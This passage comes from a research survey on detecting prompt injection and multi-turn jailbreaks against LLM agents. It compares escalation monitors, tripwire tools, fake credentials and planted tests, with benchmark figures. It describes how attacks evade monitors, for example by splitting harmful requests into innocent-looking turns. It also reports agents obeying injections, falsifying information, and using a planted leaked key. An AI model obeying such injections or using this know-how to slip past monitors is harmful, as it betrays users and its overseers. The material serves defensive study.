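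Reading the conversation accounts for only part of that difference, because ContextLure also rewrites the injection to sound more urgent or important. A separate test varied the two ingredients independently:

| | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| No detail from the conversation | 24.6% | 38.0% |
| A detail from the conversation | 29.5% | 44.6% |

The detail added about 5 to 7 percentage points, and the rewriting added about 13 to 15. In the main comparison, a rival attack called ChatInject, which exploits the formatting of chat messages, reached 32.3%. Having read the conversation therefore gave a real but modest advantage in these tests, though Han and colleagues report no margins of error for the figures in the table. The conversations were synthetic and only five messages long.

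ContextLure's attacker must already have broken in once, for instance through a malicious plug-in, to be able to read private conversations. But this attacker never sends a test, so a defender would see the agent behave normally until it reads the one harmful message.

### Port scans and network attacks

The same question arose much earlier in network security. A port scan checks which services on a computer respond to outside connections, and administrators long treated scans as a sign of a coming attack. Panjwani, Tan and colleagues (2005) tested this assumption in *An experimental evaluation to determine if port scans are precursors to an attack*. They recorded 48 days of traffic to two target computers and matched scans with attacks that had the same source and destination addresses.

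The University of Maryland's summary of the result, *U of M Engineer to IT Admins*, reports that port scans precede attacks only about 5% of the time and that more than half of attacks follow no scan of any kind. Network Computing's *Security Expert Finds Port Scans Not Tied To Hack Attacks* (2005) instead describes the 5% as the share of attacks that followed a port scan alone. It also reports that nearly three quarters of the attacks that did follow a scan came after both a port scan and a vulnerability scan, which looks for specific weaknesses.

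The magazine's wording must be correct. If port scans of every sort had preceded only 5% of attacks, and three quarters of the attacks with a prior scan involved a port scan, then at most about 7% of attacks could have followed any scan. The university is unlikely to have described the remaining 93% as "more than 50 percent". So port scans did often precede attacks, but usually alongside a more specific probe.

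For agents, this suggests that one odd word deserves less attention than an odd word followed by a search for the agent's tools or passwords, and that a defender who waits for a test will miss a large share of attacks. The comparison is limited because the study covered two machines more than twenty years ago. It also would have counted an attacker who scanned from one address and attacked from another as attacking without a scan. Network scans return results to the attacker automatically, while a web page injection that makes an agent say a phrase does not, so tests may be even rarer against agents.

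The 5% figure is the share of attacks that followed a port scan alone. An administrator who has just seen a scan needs to know what share of scans lead to an attack. Michel Cukier, who co-wrote the study, told the magazine that few do.

### Data that would link tests to attacks

To find out whether test injections predict attacks, researchers would have to follow individual attackers over time rather than count pages. Each record would need the date, the target, the injected instruction, whether the agent followed it, and something that links the same attacker's attempts, such as an account, a website, distinctive wording or the address where stolen data is sent.

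The records would also have to include people who never attack and people who never test. This invented example shows why:

| Authors of injections or other web content | Number | Later attacked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had planted a harmless test | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Had not planted a test | 800 | 80 | 10% |

Here, a fifth of the attackers tested the agent first. But people who planted a test were no more likely to attack than anyone else, so a test was useless as a warning.

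Researchers could start with public data, because the archive that Google searched comes out monthly. They could count how many sites with a harmless injection in one month had a malicious one a few months later, then do the same for similar sites that had none. They would probably find few cases, because Khodayari and colleagues found confirmed injections on only 285 hosts in their crawl. If 1% of those turned malicious, that would be about three. The method would also miss anyone who tests on one site and attacks from another.

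Companies that run agents are better placed to check whether attackers test an agent first, because they can see which pages their agents read and what the agents did next, across many users and sites. Chen and colleagues confirmed injections in nearly 58,000 pages. A collection that large could be used to test the claim if someone grouped the pages by author and sorted them by date.

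## Detecting escalation in a conversation before harm is done

An attack that builds up over several messages can be detectable even if the attacker never runs a test. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot may start with harmless questions and work up to it, and a program monitoring the conversation might raise an alarm while the requests are still mild. To be useful, the alarm has to come before the harmful reply and be rare in innocent conversations. Either condition is easy to meet alone, by raising an alarm at the first message of every conversation or by never raising one.

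Almost all the research concerns chatbots and users who try to jailbreak them. It can help an agent that reads web pages, but only if the attack takes several turns. If the hotel page immediately tells the travel agent to forward the booking emails, a detector has no earlier turns to check for warning signs.

### Detection lead

Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, proposed a measure of how early an alarm comes:

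detection lead = turn of the first harmful reply − turn of the alarm

A reply counts as harmful if at least two of three AI judges flag it. The detector reads each message from the user before the model answers, so a lead of 0 still leaves time to block the harmful reply. A lead of 1 gives a full turn's notice. A negative lead means the user already has the harmful reply.

A detector cannot identify a harmful aim until the conversation shows some sign of it, so how early it can warn of harm depends partly on the attacker. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* therefore recommends that evaluations report the earliest point at which the aim is identifiable. It also recommends testing whether a monitor's decisions stay stable as the conversation continues.

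An average lead can overstate how much warning a detector usually gives. If a detector catches three attacks with a lead of 3 and six with a lead of 0, its average lead is 1, although six of the nine alarms gave no advance warning. An attack that never sets off the alarm has no lead, and Yan and colleagues' definition has no rule for counting it, so the average means little without the share of attacks caught.

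### Adding up weak evidence

In a gradual attack, no single message may look bad enough to justify an alarm. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, looks for a small but lasting rise in a noisy series of measurements. SafeDream applies it to a conversation in four steps:

1. Score the turn. A classifier estimates the risk r, between 0 and 1, and the detector converts it to log-odds, log(r / (1 − r)).
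2. Subtract the normal level, which is the average log-odds in innocent conversations.
3. Add the difference to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm if the total has reached a chosen threshold.

In symbols, if Λ is the log-odds of a turn, κ the normal level and G the running total, which starts at zero:

G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + Λ(t) − κ)

Here is an invented attack of five turns, with a normal level of −3.0 (a risk of about 5%) and a threshold of 3.5:

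| Turn | Risk | Log-odds | Excess over normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | −3.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | −2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 15% | −1.7 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 20% | −1.4 | 1.6 | 3.7 (alarm) |
| 5 | 27% | −1.0 | 2.0 | 5.7 |

If the first harmful reply would come at turn 5, the detection lead is one turn. A detector that judged each turn alone and required a risk of 50% would never have raised an alarm. A higher cumulative threshold means fewer false alarms but less warning. Raising it from 3.5 to 5 would delay the alarm to turn 5, leaving no lead.

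An innocent conversation may include one odd message. If that message scores 20% and every other message scores 3%, the total rises to 1.6 and returns to zero four turns later. Without the floor at zero, fifty ordinary messages in a long conversation would push the total far below zero, and an attack that began afterward would have to raise it back to zero before it could start building toward the alarm.

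Averaging the scores can miss a persistent attacker, as Corll (2026) points out in *Peak + Accumulation*. If every turn scores 0.5, the average stays at 0.5 however long the conversation runs, and never reaches a threshold of 0.7. Corll's formula instead starts with the highest score of any turn and adds as much as 0.45, depending on the share of turns that look suspicious, plus bonuses for signs such as steadily rising scores. Four turns of 0.5 then score 0.95.

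Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, track how far a conversation has drifted from its original topic, how much sensitive information it has accumulated, and whether the model is refusing less often. The last signal comes closest to treating small acts of compliance as a warning. On their harder benchmark, a simple weighted sum of the three signals ranked an attack above an innocent conversation only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A trained model that used the same kinds of signals did much better.

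### About one turn of warning

SafeDream, from April 2026, uses a small classifier to read the internal activity of the model under attack. The classifier produces a risk score after each user message, and the detector adds it to a running total. When the total is near the threshold, the detector simulates the next three turns, eight times with messages from known attacks and eight times with harmless ones. If the attack messages raise the total much more than the harmless ones do, the detector raises the alarm early.

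Yan and colleagues tested the detector on three collections of multi-turn jailbreaks:

| Benchmark | Average lead | False-positive rate | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGuard-Train | 1.11 turns | 7.9% | 88.7% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 turns | 6.6% | 91.8% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 turns | 8.0% | 89.7% |

Five detectors that judge each turn alone had average leads between −0.07 and −0.89, with higher false-positive rates. The comparison is somewhat unfair to detectors that judge the model's replies, because the three AI judges also look at replies. A reply detector that agreed with them perfectly would have a lead of 0.

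The running total mainly reduced false alarms, but it also made warnings come somewhat later. Without it, the average lead on XGuard-Train rose to 1.49 turns, but the false-positive rate rose to 13.8%. Without the simulated futures, the lead fell to 0.53 turns. The full detector ranked an attack above an innocent conversation about 91% of the time, but only 63% when the researchers shuffled the turns. This is good evidence that the detector relied on how the conversation developed rather than on its topic.

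How early the warning comes depends heavily on what counts as harm. SafeDream's average lead on XGuard-Train rises from 1.11 to 1.54 if all three judges must agree that a reply is harmful, and falls to −1.53 if a flag from any one of them is enough. So by the time of the alarm, the user has often received a reply that at least one judge considered harmful. An operator who worries about borderline answers would regard the alarm as late.

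All of these results come from one 7-billion-parameter target model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Using the detector on another model requires locating the relevant internal activity again and retraining, and someone who only rents access to a commercial model cannot read its internal activity. Feng and colleagues found that frontier models resist gradual attacks much better, and nobody has shown that the attacks that still work on them can be detected a turn in advance.

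### An audit with the opposite result

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, August 2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, tried the cumulative-sum method on different attacks, and the method failed badly. The audit ran 1,000 conversations on each of six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Each attack split a harmful request across four turns.

| Outcome | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
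|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | 306 (12.11%) | 2,220 | 2,526 |
| No jailbreak ("clean") | 523 (15.1%) | 2,951 | 3,474 |

The monitor raised an alarm slightly more often in clean cases than in successful attacks. The likelihood ratio was about 0.8, so an alarm was weak evidence that the attack had *not* succeeded. Alarm rates also didn't reflect how vulnerable each model was. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 75.7% of the time and the monitor flagged 12.7% of its conversations, while attacks on Gemma 4 succeeded 21.0% of the time and the monitor flagged 26.8%.

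Pratap and colleagues attribute the problem to each turn looking innocent. When an attacker breaks a request into polite, ordinary questions, every turn scores near the normal level. Subtracting that level leaves almost no excess, and the total is still close to zero after four turns. CUSUM is mathematically guaranteed to have the shortest possible delay for a given rate of false alarms, but the guarantee assumes that the excess is negative on average in innocent conversations and positive on average once an attack begins. In these attacks, the average excess apparently wasn't positive.

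The audit makes the method look worse than it is. It counts a conversation as "clean" if no jailbreak succeeded, but the researchers were attacking the models throughout, so most of these conversations were presumably failed attacks. An alarm during a failed attack is hardly a mistake. If the alarms ended conversations, as the rule prescribes, some of the 523 may even be attacks that the monitor stopped.

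Even if all 523 were attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, the monitor would have caught only 829 of 3,049, or 27%, still far below SafeDream's 89%.

### Scoring and data

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the scoring. SafeDream's classifier was trained on thousands of attacks of the same kind as those in the test, and it reads the model's internal activity after the whole conversation so far. The audit scored turns with keywords in half of its runs and with a language model in the other half, then pooled the results. A keyword scorer is unlikely to catch an attack that avoids suspicious words. Pratap and colleagues also had to choose the cumulative rule themselves, because the published monitor they were auditing doesn't specify one. They suggest that individual steps looked more suspicious in the monitor's own benchmark, where it had stopped 93% of attacks.

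Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, independently support the diagnosis. They tested a detector that, like SafeDream's, uses signals from inside the model, but reads only the user's messages. They compared 149 successful Crescendo attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with 2,000 real conversations between people and chatbots. When the detector scored one message at a time, the attack got the higher score 50% of the time, no better than chance. When it scored three messages together, the attack got the higher score only 31% of the time, which means the attackers' messages usually scored as more harmless than those of ordinary users.

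Corll's phrase-matching formula had the same weakness. It caught 90.8% of attacks assembled from known injection phrases, with false alarms in 1.20% of conversations, but it caught none of the Crescendo-style attacks in another collection.

More context did not reliably help Sheta and colleagues' detector. On human-written attacks, scoring each message separately worked better than scoring the whole history as one text on Llama, but worse on Qwen2.5-7B. They think that ordinary messages dilute the signal from the few that matter. Joining messages into one text is different from adding up their scores, but the result is a reason not to assume that a detector improves whenever it sees more of the conversation.

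The choice of innocent conversations probably matters even more for the false-positive rate. Sheta and colleagues set a threshold that flagged 8.74% of innocent conversations written by an AI model, but it flagged 90.85% of innocent conversations from real users. Real users role-play, argue, paste in odd text and ask about sensitive subjects. The AI-written conversations were also shorter, which may explain part of the difference.

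SafeDream took its innocent conversations from GPT-4o and sensibly matched them to the topics of the attacks. But it also replaced any conversation that one of the three judges flagged, which removed the borderline cases most likely to cause false alarms. Its false-alarm rate of about 8% could therefore be much too low for real traffic. The audit's 15.1% is also weak evidence about real traffic, because its negative examples were mostly attacks.

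A flaw in a benchmark can also let a detector score well without recognizing escalation. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a widely used collection, every gradual attack has three user messages and every comparison case has one, so a detector could get a perfect score by counting messages. They also tested Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, on two sets in which attacks and innocent conversations had equal numbers of turns. It was nearly perfect on AI-written conversations, but on human-written attacks and real innocent chats, it ranked an attack above an innocent chat only about 70% of the time.

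SafeDream and the audit therefore contradict each other less than their headline numbers suggest. The cumulative-sum method works when the scores rise before the harm, but it can't make them rise. Running SafeDream's classifier on the audit's attacks and on real conversations would show how much of SafeDream's success depends on the data.

### Waiting for the reply

A detector has more evidence if it can read the model's reply before the user does. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) does this with explicit rules instead of a trained classifier. Its program looks for 15 kinds of facts, such as whether the user has stated a harmful objective, whether the user is asking the model to continue, and whether the reply contains procedural detail. Ten rules combine these facts. One matches if the user states a harmful objective and, in the next turn, asks the model to continue and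 gets a substantive answer with specific details.

Every rule requires evidence from the reply, so a suspicious user message alone can't set off the alarm. The program holds each drafted reply in a buffer until it passes. An alarm at the first harmful reply has a lead of 0 by Yan and colleagues' definition, but for text it is as good as an earlier warning because the user never sees the reply.

SpecGuard caught 98.4% of the positive cases in the Chinese version of SafeDialBench, 96.9% in the English version and 90.7% in SafeMTData. Its false-positive rates were 2.8%, 10.7% and 3.6%, respectively. In SafeDialBench, a case is negative if the assistant's replies broke no safety rule, so some negatives may be failed attacks rather than innocent chats.

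Six of the ten rules link one turn to the next. Li, Chen and colleagues found that these six added 25, 172 and 184 detections on the three sets, along with 1, 14 and 5 false alarms. The added detections justify the extra false alarms but make up only about 1%, 9% and 12% of all detections. Once the detector could read the reply, a single exchange was usually enough to reveal the attack. Each alarm includes the rule and the passages that triggered it, which a human reviewer can check.

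Conf-Guard, from November 2026, takes up a different problem, which is how to choose the threshold. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, start with any score that is supposed to separate attacks from innocent conversations. They collect attack conversations, label the turn at which each one produces an unsafe reply, and find the least strict threshold that would have stopped enough of them in time. "Enough" is slightly more than the target share γ, to allow for the limited sample. The method then guarantees, for a new attack conversation:

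probability that the conversation stops before the user sees an unsafe reply ≥ γ

The guarantee holds if the new attack is exchangeable with the ones used to set the threshold. Roughly, this means it comes from the same pool, so nobody could tell from the data which conversation arrived last. The turns within a conversation can depend on one another in any way, so the attacker can adapt to each reply, as long as the attackers in the calibration set did the same.

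The guarantee doesn't cover innocent conversations, so a system that ends every conversation before the first reply would satisfy it. Nor does it give the probability that an alarm is real. Because it is an average over all attacks in the pool, one rare kind could succeed every time without breaking a 95% guarantee. It also doesn't cover new attack techniques. When the researchers calibrated on some strategies and tested on others, the target still held in most but not all cases.

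The guarantee is also useless when the calibration set is very small, because the only threshold that meets it stops every conversation. The required share of stopped attacks is γ × (n + 1) / n, where n is the number of attacks in the set. With a 95% target and fewer than 19 attacks, this share exceeds 100%.

The guarantee's usefulness depends on the score. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem set the threshold so that the system would wrongly halt 5% of innocent conversations, then measured the share of attacks that got at least one unsafe reply through. That share was between 3.4% and 12.5% when AI models wrote the attacks. When human testers wrote the attacks and the innocent conversations came from real users, it was 19.8% against an ordinary target model and 47.2% against one set up to comply easily. Judging by the percentages, each test probably used fewer than a hundred human-written attacks,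 but the drop in performance is consistent with what Sheta and colleagues found with real conversations.

### When about 1% of alarms are real

Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is an attack and that a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 7.9%, SafeDream's figure on XGuard-Train. In 100,000 conversations, the detector would flag 90 of the 100 attacks and 7,892 of the 99,900 innocent conversations. As with the language switches, most alarms would be false, and only about 1% (90 of 7,982) would be real. Even with Corll's false-positive rate of 1.20%, only about 7% would be real.

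Ending the conversation at every alarm would cut off nearly 8% of innocent users. Having a person review every alarm is not much better, because 7,982 alarms at two minutes each would take 266 hours, or about three hours for each attack found. With 88 false alarms for every real one, a response is worthwhile only if the harm it does to an innocent user is less than about 1/88 of the harm it prevents in an attack.

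Mishra and colleagues suggest responses that cause little disruption and let the conversation continue: a warning, some added friction, a log entry for later audit, or a switch to a stricter policy. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026), which watches a stream of prompts for new kinds of attack, adds its alarm to an existing guardrail rather than replacing it.

A detector that takes little compute can also select which conversations get a check that takes more. If a second detector caught 90% of the attacks flagged by the first and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent conversations, 81 real alarms and 79 false ones would be left, few enough for people to read. That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. An innocent conversation that one detector flags may well be flagged by the other too.

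The best response to an alarm about an agent is probably to restrict what the agent can do for the rest of the session. The travel agent could keep searching for hotels but ask its user before sending mail to a new address. This would delay an innocent user by a few seconds, and only if they wanted to write to a new address. Sheta and colleagues warn that a single response from an agent can trigger irreversible actions, so a check that holds back only the text of the reply would come too late. The harness would also have to hold each tool call until the check is complete.

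## Tripwires and planted tests inside an agent

Conversation monitors have to judge whether a message looks suspicious. Defenders can avoid much of that judgment by placing tripwires and planted tests in the agent's surroundings. A tripwire is a trap, such as a fake tool or password, that legitimate work should never touch. It raises an alarm if a compromised agent uses it. A planted test is an injection that the defenders write themselves and hide in material the agent reads, to measure how often the agent obeys. Tripwires can catch a real attacker, but if no alarm goes off, the defenders can't tell whether the agent resisted an attack or never met one. Planted tests measure resistance but don't detect real attackers.

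### Fake tools, fake credentials and approved values

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) puts three kinds of checks between an agent and its tools. They examine each tool call before it runs, so an alarm can still stop the action.

Fake tools are listed beside the agent's real ones. Rassul and Rashid added three, with descriptions that would interest an attacker and names so plainly malicious that an agent doing legitimate work should never pick them. Calling one only returns an error. Fake credentials are passwords and keys that don't give access to anything. They planted five, and their monitor searches every outgoing tool call for them.

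A list of approved values limits what the agent can pass to a real tool. For example, bank transfers may go only to known accounts, and email only to approved domains. The list isn't quite a tripwire, because legitimate tasks sometimes need unlisted values.

If the travel agent obeyed version C of the hotel page, it would use its real mail tool and wouldn't use a password, so only the list of approved addresses would raise an alarm. But the list would also raise an alarm whenever the user picks a new hotel, because the agent then writes to a new address.

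Fake credentials work only if a thief might take one by mistake. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for this. Suppose the model can see m real credentials and k fake ones, the thief takes one at random, and the detector misses a share β of the fakes that leak. Then:

chance of an alarm = k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With one real password, four fakes and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detecting the theft is 76%. Each added fake helps less than the last, and it takes 19 of them to raise the chance that the thief takes a fake to 95%. Keeping the real password out of the model's view works better, because anything the thief takes is then fake. In Chauhan and Revankar's prototype, the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials separately.

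The formula assumes that the thief can't tell fake credentials from real ones. Fakes made from a template may have the wrong length or an odd prefix, so Chauhan and Revankar generate theirs from the character patterns of real credentials in the same format. Even a perfect imitation fails if the text reveals which password the agent uses.

### What AgentShield caught

Rassul and Rashid tested their checks in AgentDojo, with 128 attacks in each of its four environments, or 512 runs per model. The attacks were written in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish.

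| Model | Runs with an alarm | Fake-tool alarms | Approved-value alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 15 | 120 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.5% | 59 | 127 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.8% | 0 | 105 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25.8% | 8 | 106 |

The approved-value check produced 458 of the 540 alarms in the last two columns and the most alarms on every model. Most of AgentShield's alarms therefore come from the old security measure of restricting payments and messages to known recipients, rather than from deception.

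The paper's account of Llama 3.3 contradicts these counts. According to the text, only the fake credentials triggered alarms on that model, but the table shows 105 approved-value alarms. An alarm rate of 25.8% means about 132 runs had alarms, so at least 27 runs must have had an alarm from another check, and the fake credentials are the only check left. Yet the paper also reports that fake credentials never triggered an alarm in the standard tests. The simplest explanation is that they triggered a few dozen and that both statements are wrong.

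AgentShield raised an alarm in only a quarter to a third of runs, partly because in many runs the agent ignored the attack and there was nothing to catch. Rassul and Rashid therefore emphasize the attacks that succeeded, of which AgentShield caught 117 of 129 (90.7%) on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. In a comparison with another defense, also with 512 runs per model, attacks succeeded in 0% of runs on undefended GPT-5-mini and 10.0% on undefended GPT-4o-mini, which is about 51 runs rather than 129. The larger counts must use a looser definition of success, perhaps including any run in which the agent did something the attacker wanted. If a suspicious call was enough to count as a success, a check for suspicious calls would inevitably score well.

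The approved-value alarms also varied little across the four models, from 105 to 127, although the success rates in that comparison ran from 0% to 10.0%. Some of the alarms may come from agents that started an attack but didn't finish it. Others may be false alarms, which Rassul and Rashid tested for on only one of the models.

That test ran GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks five times each, with no attacks. None of the 485 runs raised an alarm, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.79% on the false-positive rate. The result depends on how complete the list of approved values was. It would be harder to write such a list for an agent that deals with new hotels every week.

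Rassul and Rashid also wrote 48 attacks for attackers who know something about the defense, from its mere existence to all its details. They ran each one in three languages, three times:

| Model | Runs | Successful attacks | Caught | Missed | Fake-tool alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 429 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 429 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 432 | 17 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
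| DeepSeek-V3 | 432 | 24 | 22 | 2 | 16 |

GPT-5-mini called fake tools 52 times even though no attack on it succeeded. A fake tool can therefore reveal that an agent is obeying an attacker before the agent does any harm.

### When an innocent agent takes the bait

Tripwires appeal to defenders because an alarm should need no interpretation. Munirathinam (2026) claims in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that fake tools have 100% precision, meaning that every alarm is a real attack, because no innocent request leads to them. The supporting evidence is 20 unit tests, which check that the code fires when it should but don't measure how often an innocent agent calls a fake tool. One mode of the detector also fires when the input mentions a fake tool's name, so an article about the detector could set it off.

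In a small lab study from November 2026, a legitimate agent used a key planted to catch attackers. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes several AI agents attacking a mock records service while one legitimate agent tried to use it. The legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it opened a debugging page, found a planted key that looked like a leak, used that one instead and lost its access. In another run, with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the planted key and left it alone. Single runs can't give a false-alarm rate, but the first run shows that the claim of perfect precision is wrong for at least some traps and models.

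Ghifiardi also measured what a trap adds to ordinary security. The attacking agent, a model with 4 billion parameters, stole the records in all 20 sessions when the debugging page leaked a real key. It failed in all 20 sessions with the page removed and in all 20 with a fake key on the page. The fake key exposed the attacker in 19 sessions but prevented no more thefts than removing the page did. In an earlier run, a larger model ignored every decoy because a real key was within reach. These agents were attackers from the start, so they may not behave like a helpful agent hijacked through a web page. Still, restricting the travel agent's mail tool would probably protect its user more than adding a fake tool next to it.

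When attacks are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make most alarms false. If 1 session in 1,000 includes a successful attack and the traps catch 90% of those attacks, only 10% of alarms would be real at a false-positive rate of 0.79%, compared with 90% at a rate of 0.01%. Both rates are compatible with seeing no false alarms in 485 runs.

### Why "marigold" trips nothing

All three of AgentShield's checks inspect tool calls. An agent that ends its reply with "marigold" or switches to Portuguese makes no unusual call, so it triggers none of them. Rassul and Rashid acknowledge a related gap, since an attack that needs only approved tools, recipients and values looks like normal work. Tripwires can therefore catch some consequential actions, but they can't provide early warning from a small deviation that appears only in the agent's reply.

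*Springdrift* (2026) describes software that runs agents over long periods and tests each incoming request with fresh random tokens before the main safety check. One probe looks for signs that the model has followed injected instructions instead of its own, and another checks whether a random token has leaked into the output. If either probe detects a problem, the system rejects the input, so a harmless deviation in a trial run blocks the text before the agent can act on it. If the model returns an error, the system treats the result as inconclusive, and it alerts the operator after three such errors in a row. The probes would probably miss an injection that waits for a later event, because it wouldn't affect the model's behavior during the trial.

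### Planting a test

Defenders who want to know how often their agent obeys planted instructions should test it with their own before an attacker plants any. If a test tries to make the agent output a particular phrase, that phrase should be a new random string each time, because an old one may survive in the agent's notes or logs, and the agent could repeat it without obeying the new instruction.

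Planted tests belong in every kind of source the agent reads: web pages, emails, calendar entries, shared files and the output of each tool. An agent that ignores instructions on a web page may still follow them in an email from a colleague. Each test also needs a clean version of the same source for comparison, and many repetitions, because an agent may follow the same planted instruction on some runs and ignore it on others.

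Defenders should test every release as well. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the ranking of retrieved documents changes, or the document collection has a major update. A fixed set lets defenders compare releases, but it becomes outdated. When Guy moved his SpecterOps agent from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6, his old attacks failed, but revised ones soon worked. A fixed set would have recorded the improvement and missed the new weakness, so defenders also need to add new tests.

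Testing only whether an agent prints a planted phrase would be misleading, because the Claude Sonnet model that Watson and colleagues tested never printed the marker but often falsified information. Defenders should therefore also test whether planted instructions can make the agent take harmless actions that change something. They could try to make the travel agent save an empty draft, label a dummy email or write to an address they own, all in a test account with invented data. An instruction to call a fake tool would test both the agent and the alarm. Some instructions should resemble part of the user's task, since Gong and colleagues found that models resist those less, and some should take effect only after a later event.

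The scoring must check both the tool-call log and the reply, but it must not count a marker that the agent only quotes in a warning.

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose the agent passes every test. If it fails each independent test with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

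(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 tests without a failure, defenders can use the rule of three to say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in 300 tests raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

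For AgentShield's 485 quiet runs, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.62%. Rassul and Rashid report 0.79% because they used a formula for an interval with both a lower and an upper limit. Ghifiardi's 20 sessions without a theft give a much higher limit on the failure rate, 15% by the rule and 16.1% in Ghifiardi's report.

The tests must be independent, and repetitions of one test often aren't. If an agent responds to the same page in nearly the same way every time, 300 runs on that page provide little more information than one. AgentShield's 485 runs were five repetitions of 97 tasks. If the repetitions added no information, the rule would give about 3.1% instead of 0.62%. The correct figure is probably between the two.

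The limit also applies only to the kind of test the defenders ran, so a clean result on fixed tests is almost no evidence that an agent would resist an attacker who keeps trying. In the attacks by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 fell for 0.49% of unmodified injections. At that rate, it would have a 23% chance of passing all 300 such tests. Once the attacker could revise the injections, attacks succeeded on 65% of the same tasks.

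### Passing the test by ignoring the text

An agent can also pass for a bad reason. If it discards everything in untrusted text that is phrased as an instruction, it will never print "marigold", but it may also leave out information the user needs. For example, the hotel page might ask guests to email the front desk if they will arrive after 6 p.m., and a user who isn't told this could be locked out.

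*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, June 2026) measured this kind of damage with 1,168 cases. In one, the model must list the universities in a text that contains an injected question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the injection answers "California". One that treats the question as part of the text adds Stanford to its list, and one that ignores the question leaves Stanford out. If the injection were an order to say a certain word, the last two models would produce the same list, so the test couldn't tell them apart.

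SecAlign defends Llama 3.1 8B by training it to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction, while DefensiveTokens adds specially optimized tokens to the model's input.

| Model | Obeyed the injection | Ignored the injected text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 7.7% |
| With SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% |
| With DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% |

The model with DefensiveTokens lost the text about twice as often as the model with the other defense, but the two would score almost equally on a test that counted only obedience.

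Agents with tools had the same problem. In 252 scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash never called the attacker's tool, but they ignored the inserted text in 46.8%, 32.9% and 27.4% of cases, respectively. Hermon and colleagues point out that whether ignoring the text is harmful depends on the task. A translator has to keep every sentence, while someone summarizing reviews can leave out an odd one.

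Much of the loss seems avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model further, rewarding it most for processing the injected text as data. On document editing, a task they had left out of the training, the model then ignored the injected text in 16.8% of cases, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed it less than 1% of the time. Defenders can test for the same fault by planting some instructions that the agent should pass on to its user.

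### Flagging an injection and following it anyway

Defenders can screen each page before the agent reads it instead of relying on the agent. Chen and colleagues asked 16 models to identify the injected pages in a set of 18,350, half of them clean. They presented each page as HTML, as simplified text, and as the outline that screen readers use. Judging by its accuracy, GPT-6 Astra caught about 96% of the injections, but wrongly flagged 13.82% to 15.10% of clean pages, depending on the format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged fewer than 5% but missed more injections.

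A small detector that Chen and colleagues trained for the purpose did better, with false-positive rates of 1.35% to 7.40%, although it had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection. When used to block pages for a working agent, it blocked 6.93% of clean pages. The share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 97.85% to 91.21%, so nearly every wrongly blocked page must have caused a task to fail.

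Recognizing an injection doesn't reliably stop a model from obeying it. In Chen and colleagues' study, models flagged 74.15% of the injections they followed (8,182 of 11,035 cases across 15 models). A high figure is to be expected for the strongest models because they flag nearly every injected page, so most of the injections they follow will be ones they can flag.

The judge also counted partial compliance as following the injection, including small deviations such as sending an unrequested message or answering in a format that the injection demanded. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages. In the separate attack experiment, unmodified injections achieved the attacker's whole goal on only 2.05% of tasks. The two experiments used different samples and set-ups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that partial compliance is far more common than a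 completed attack.

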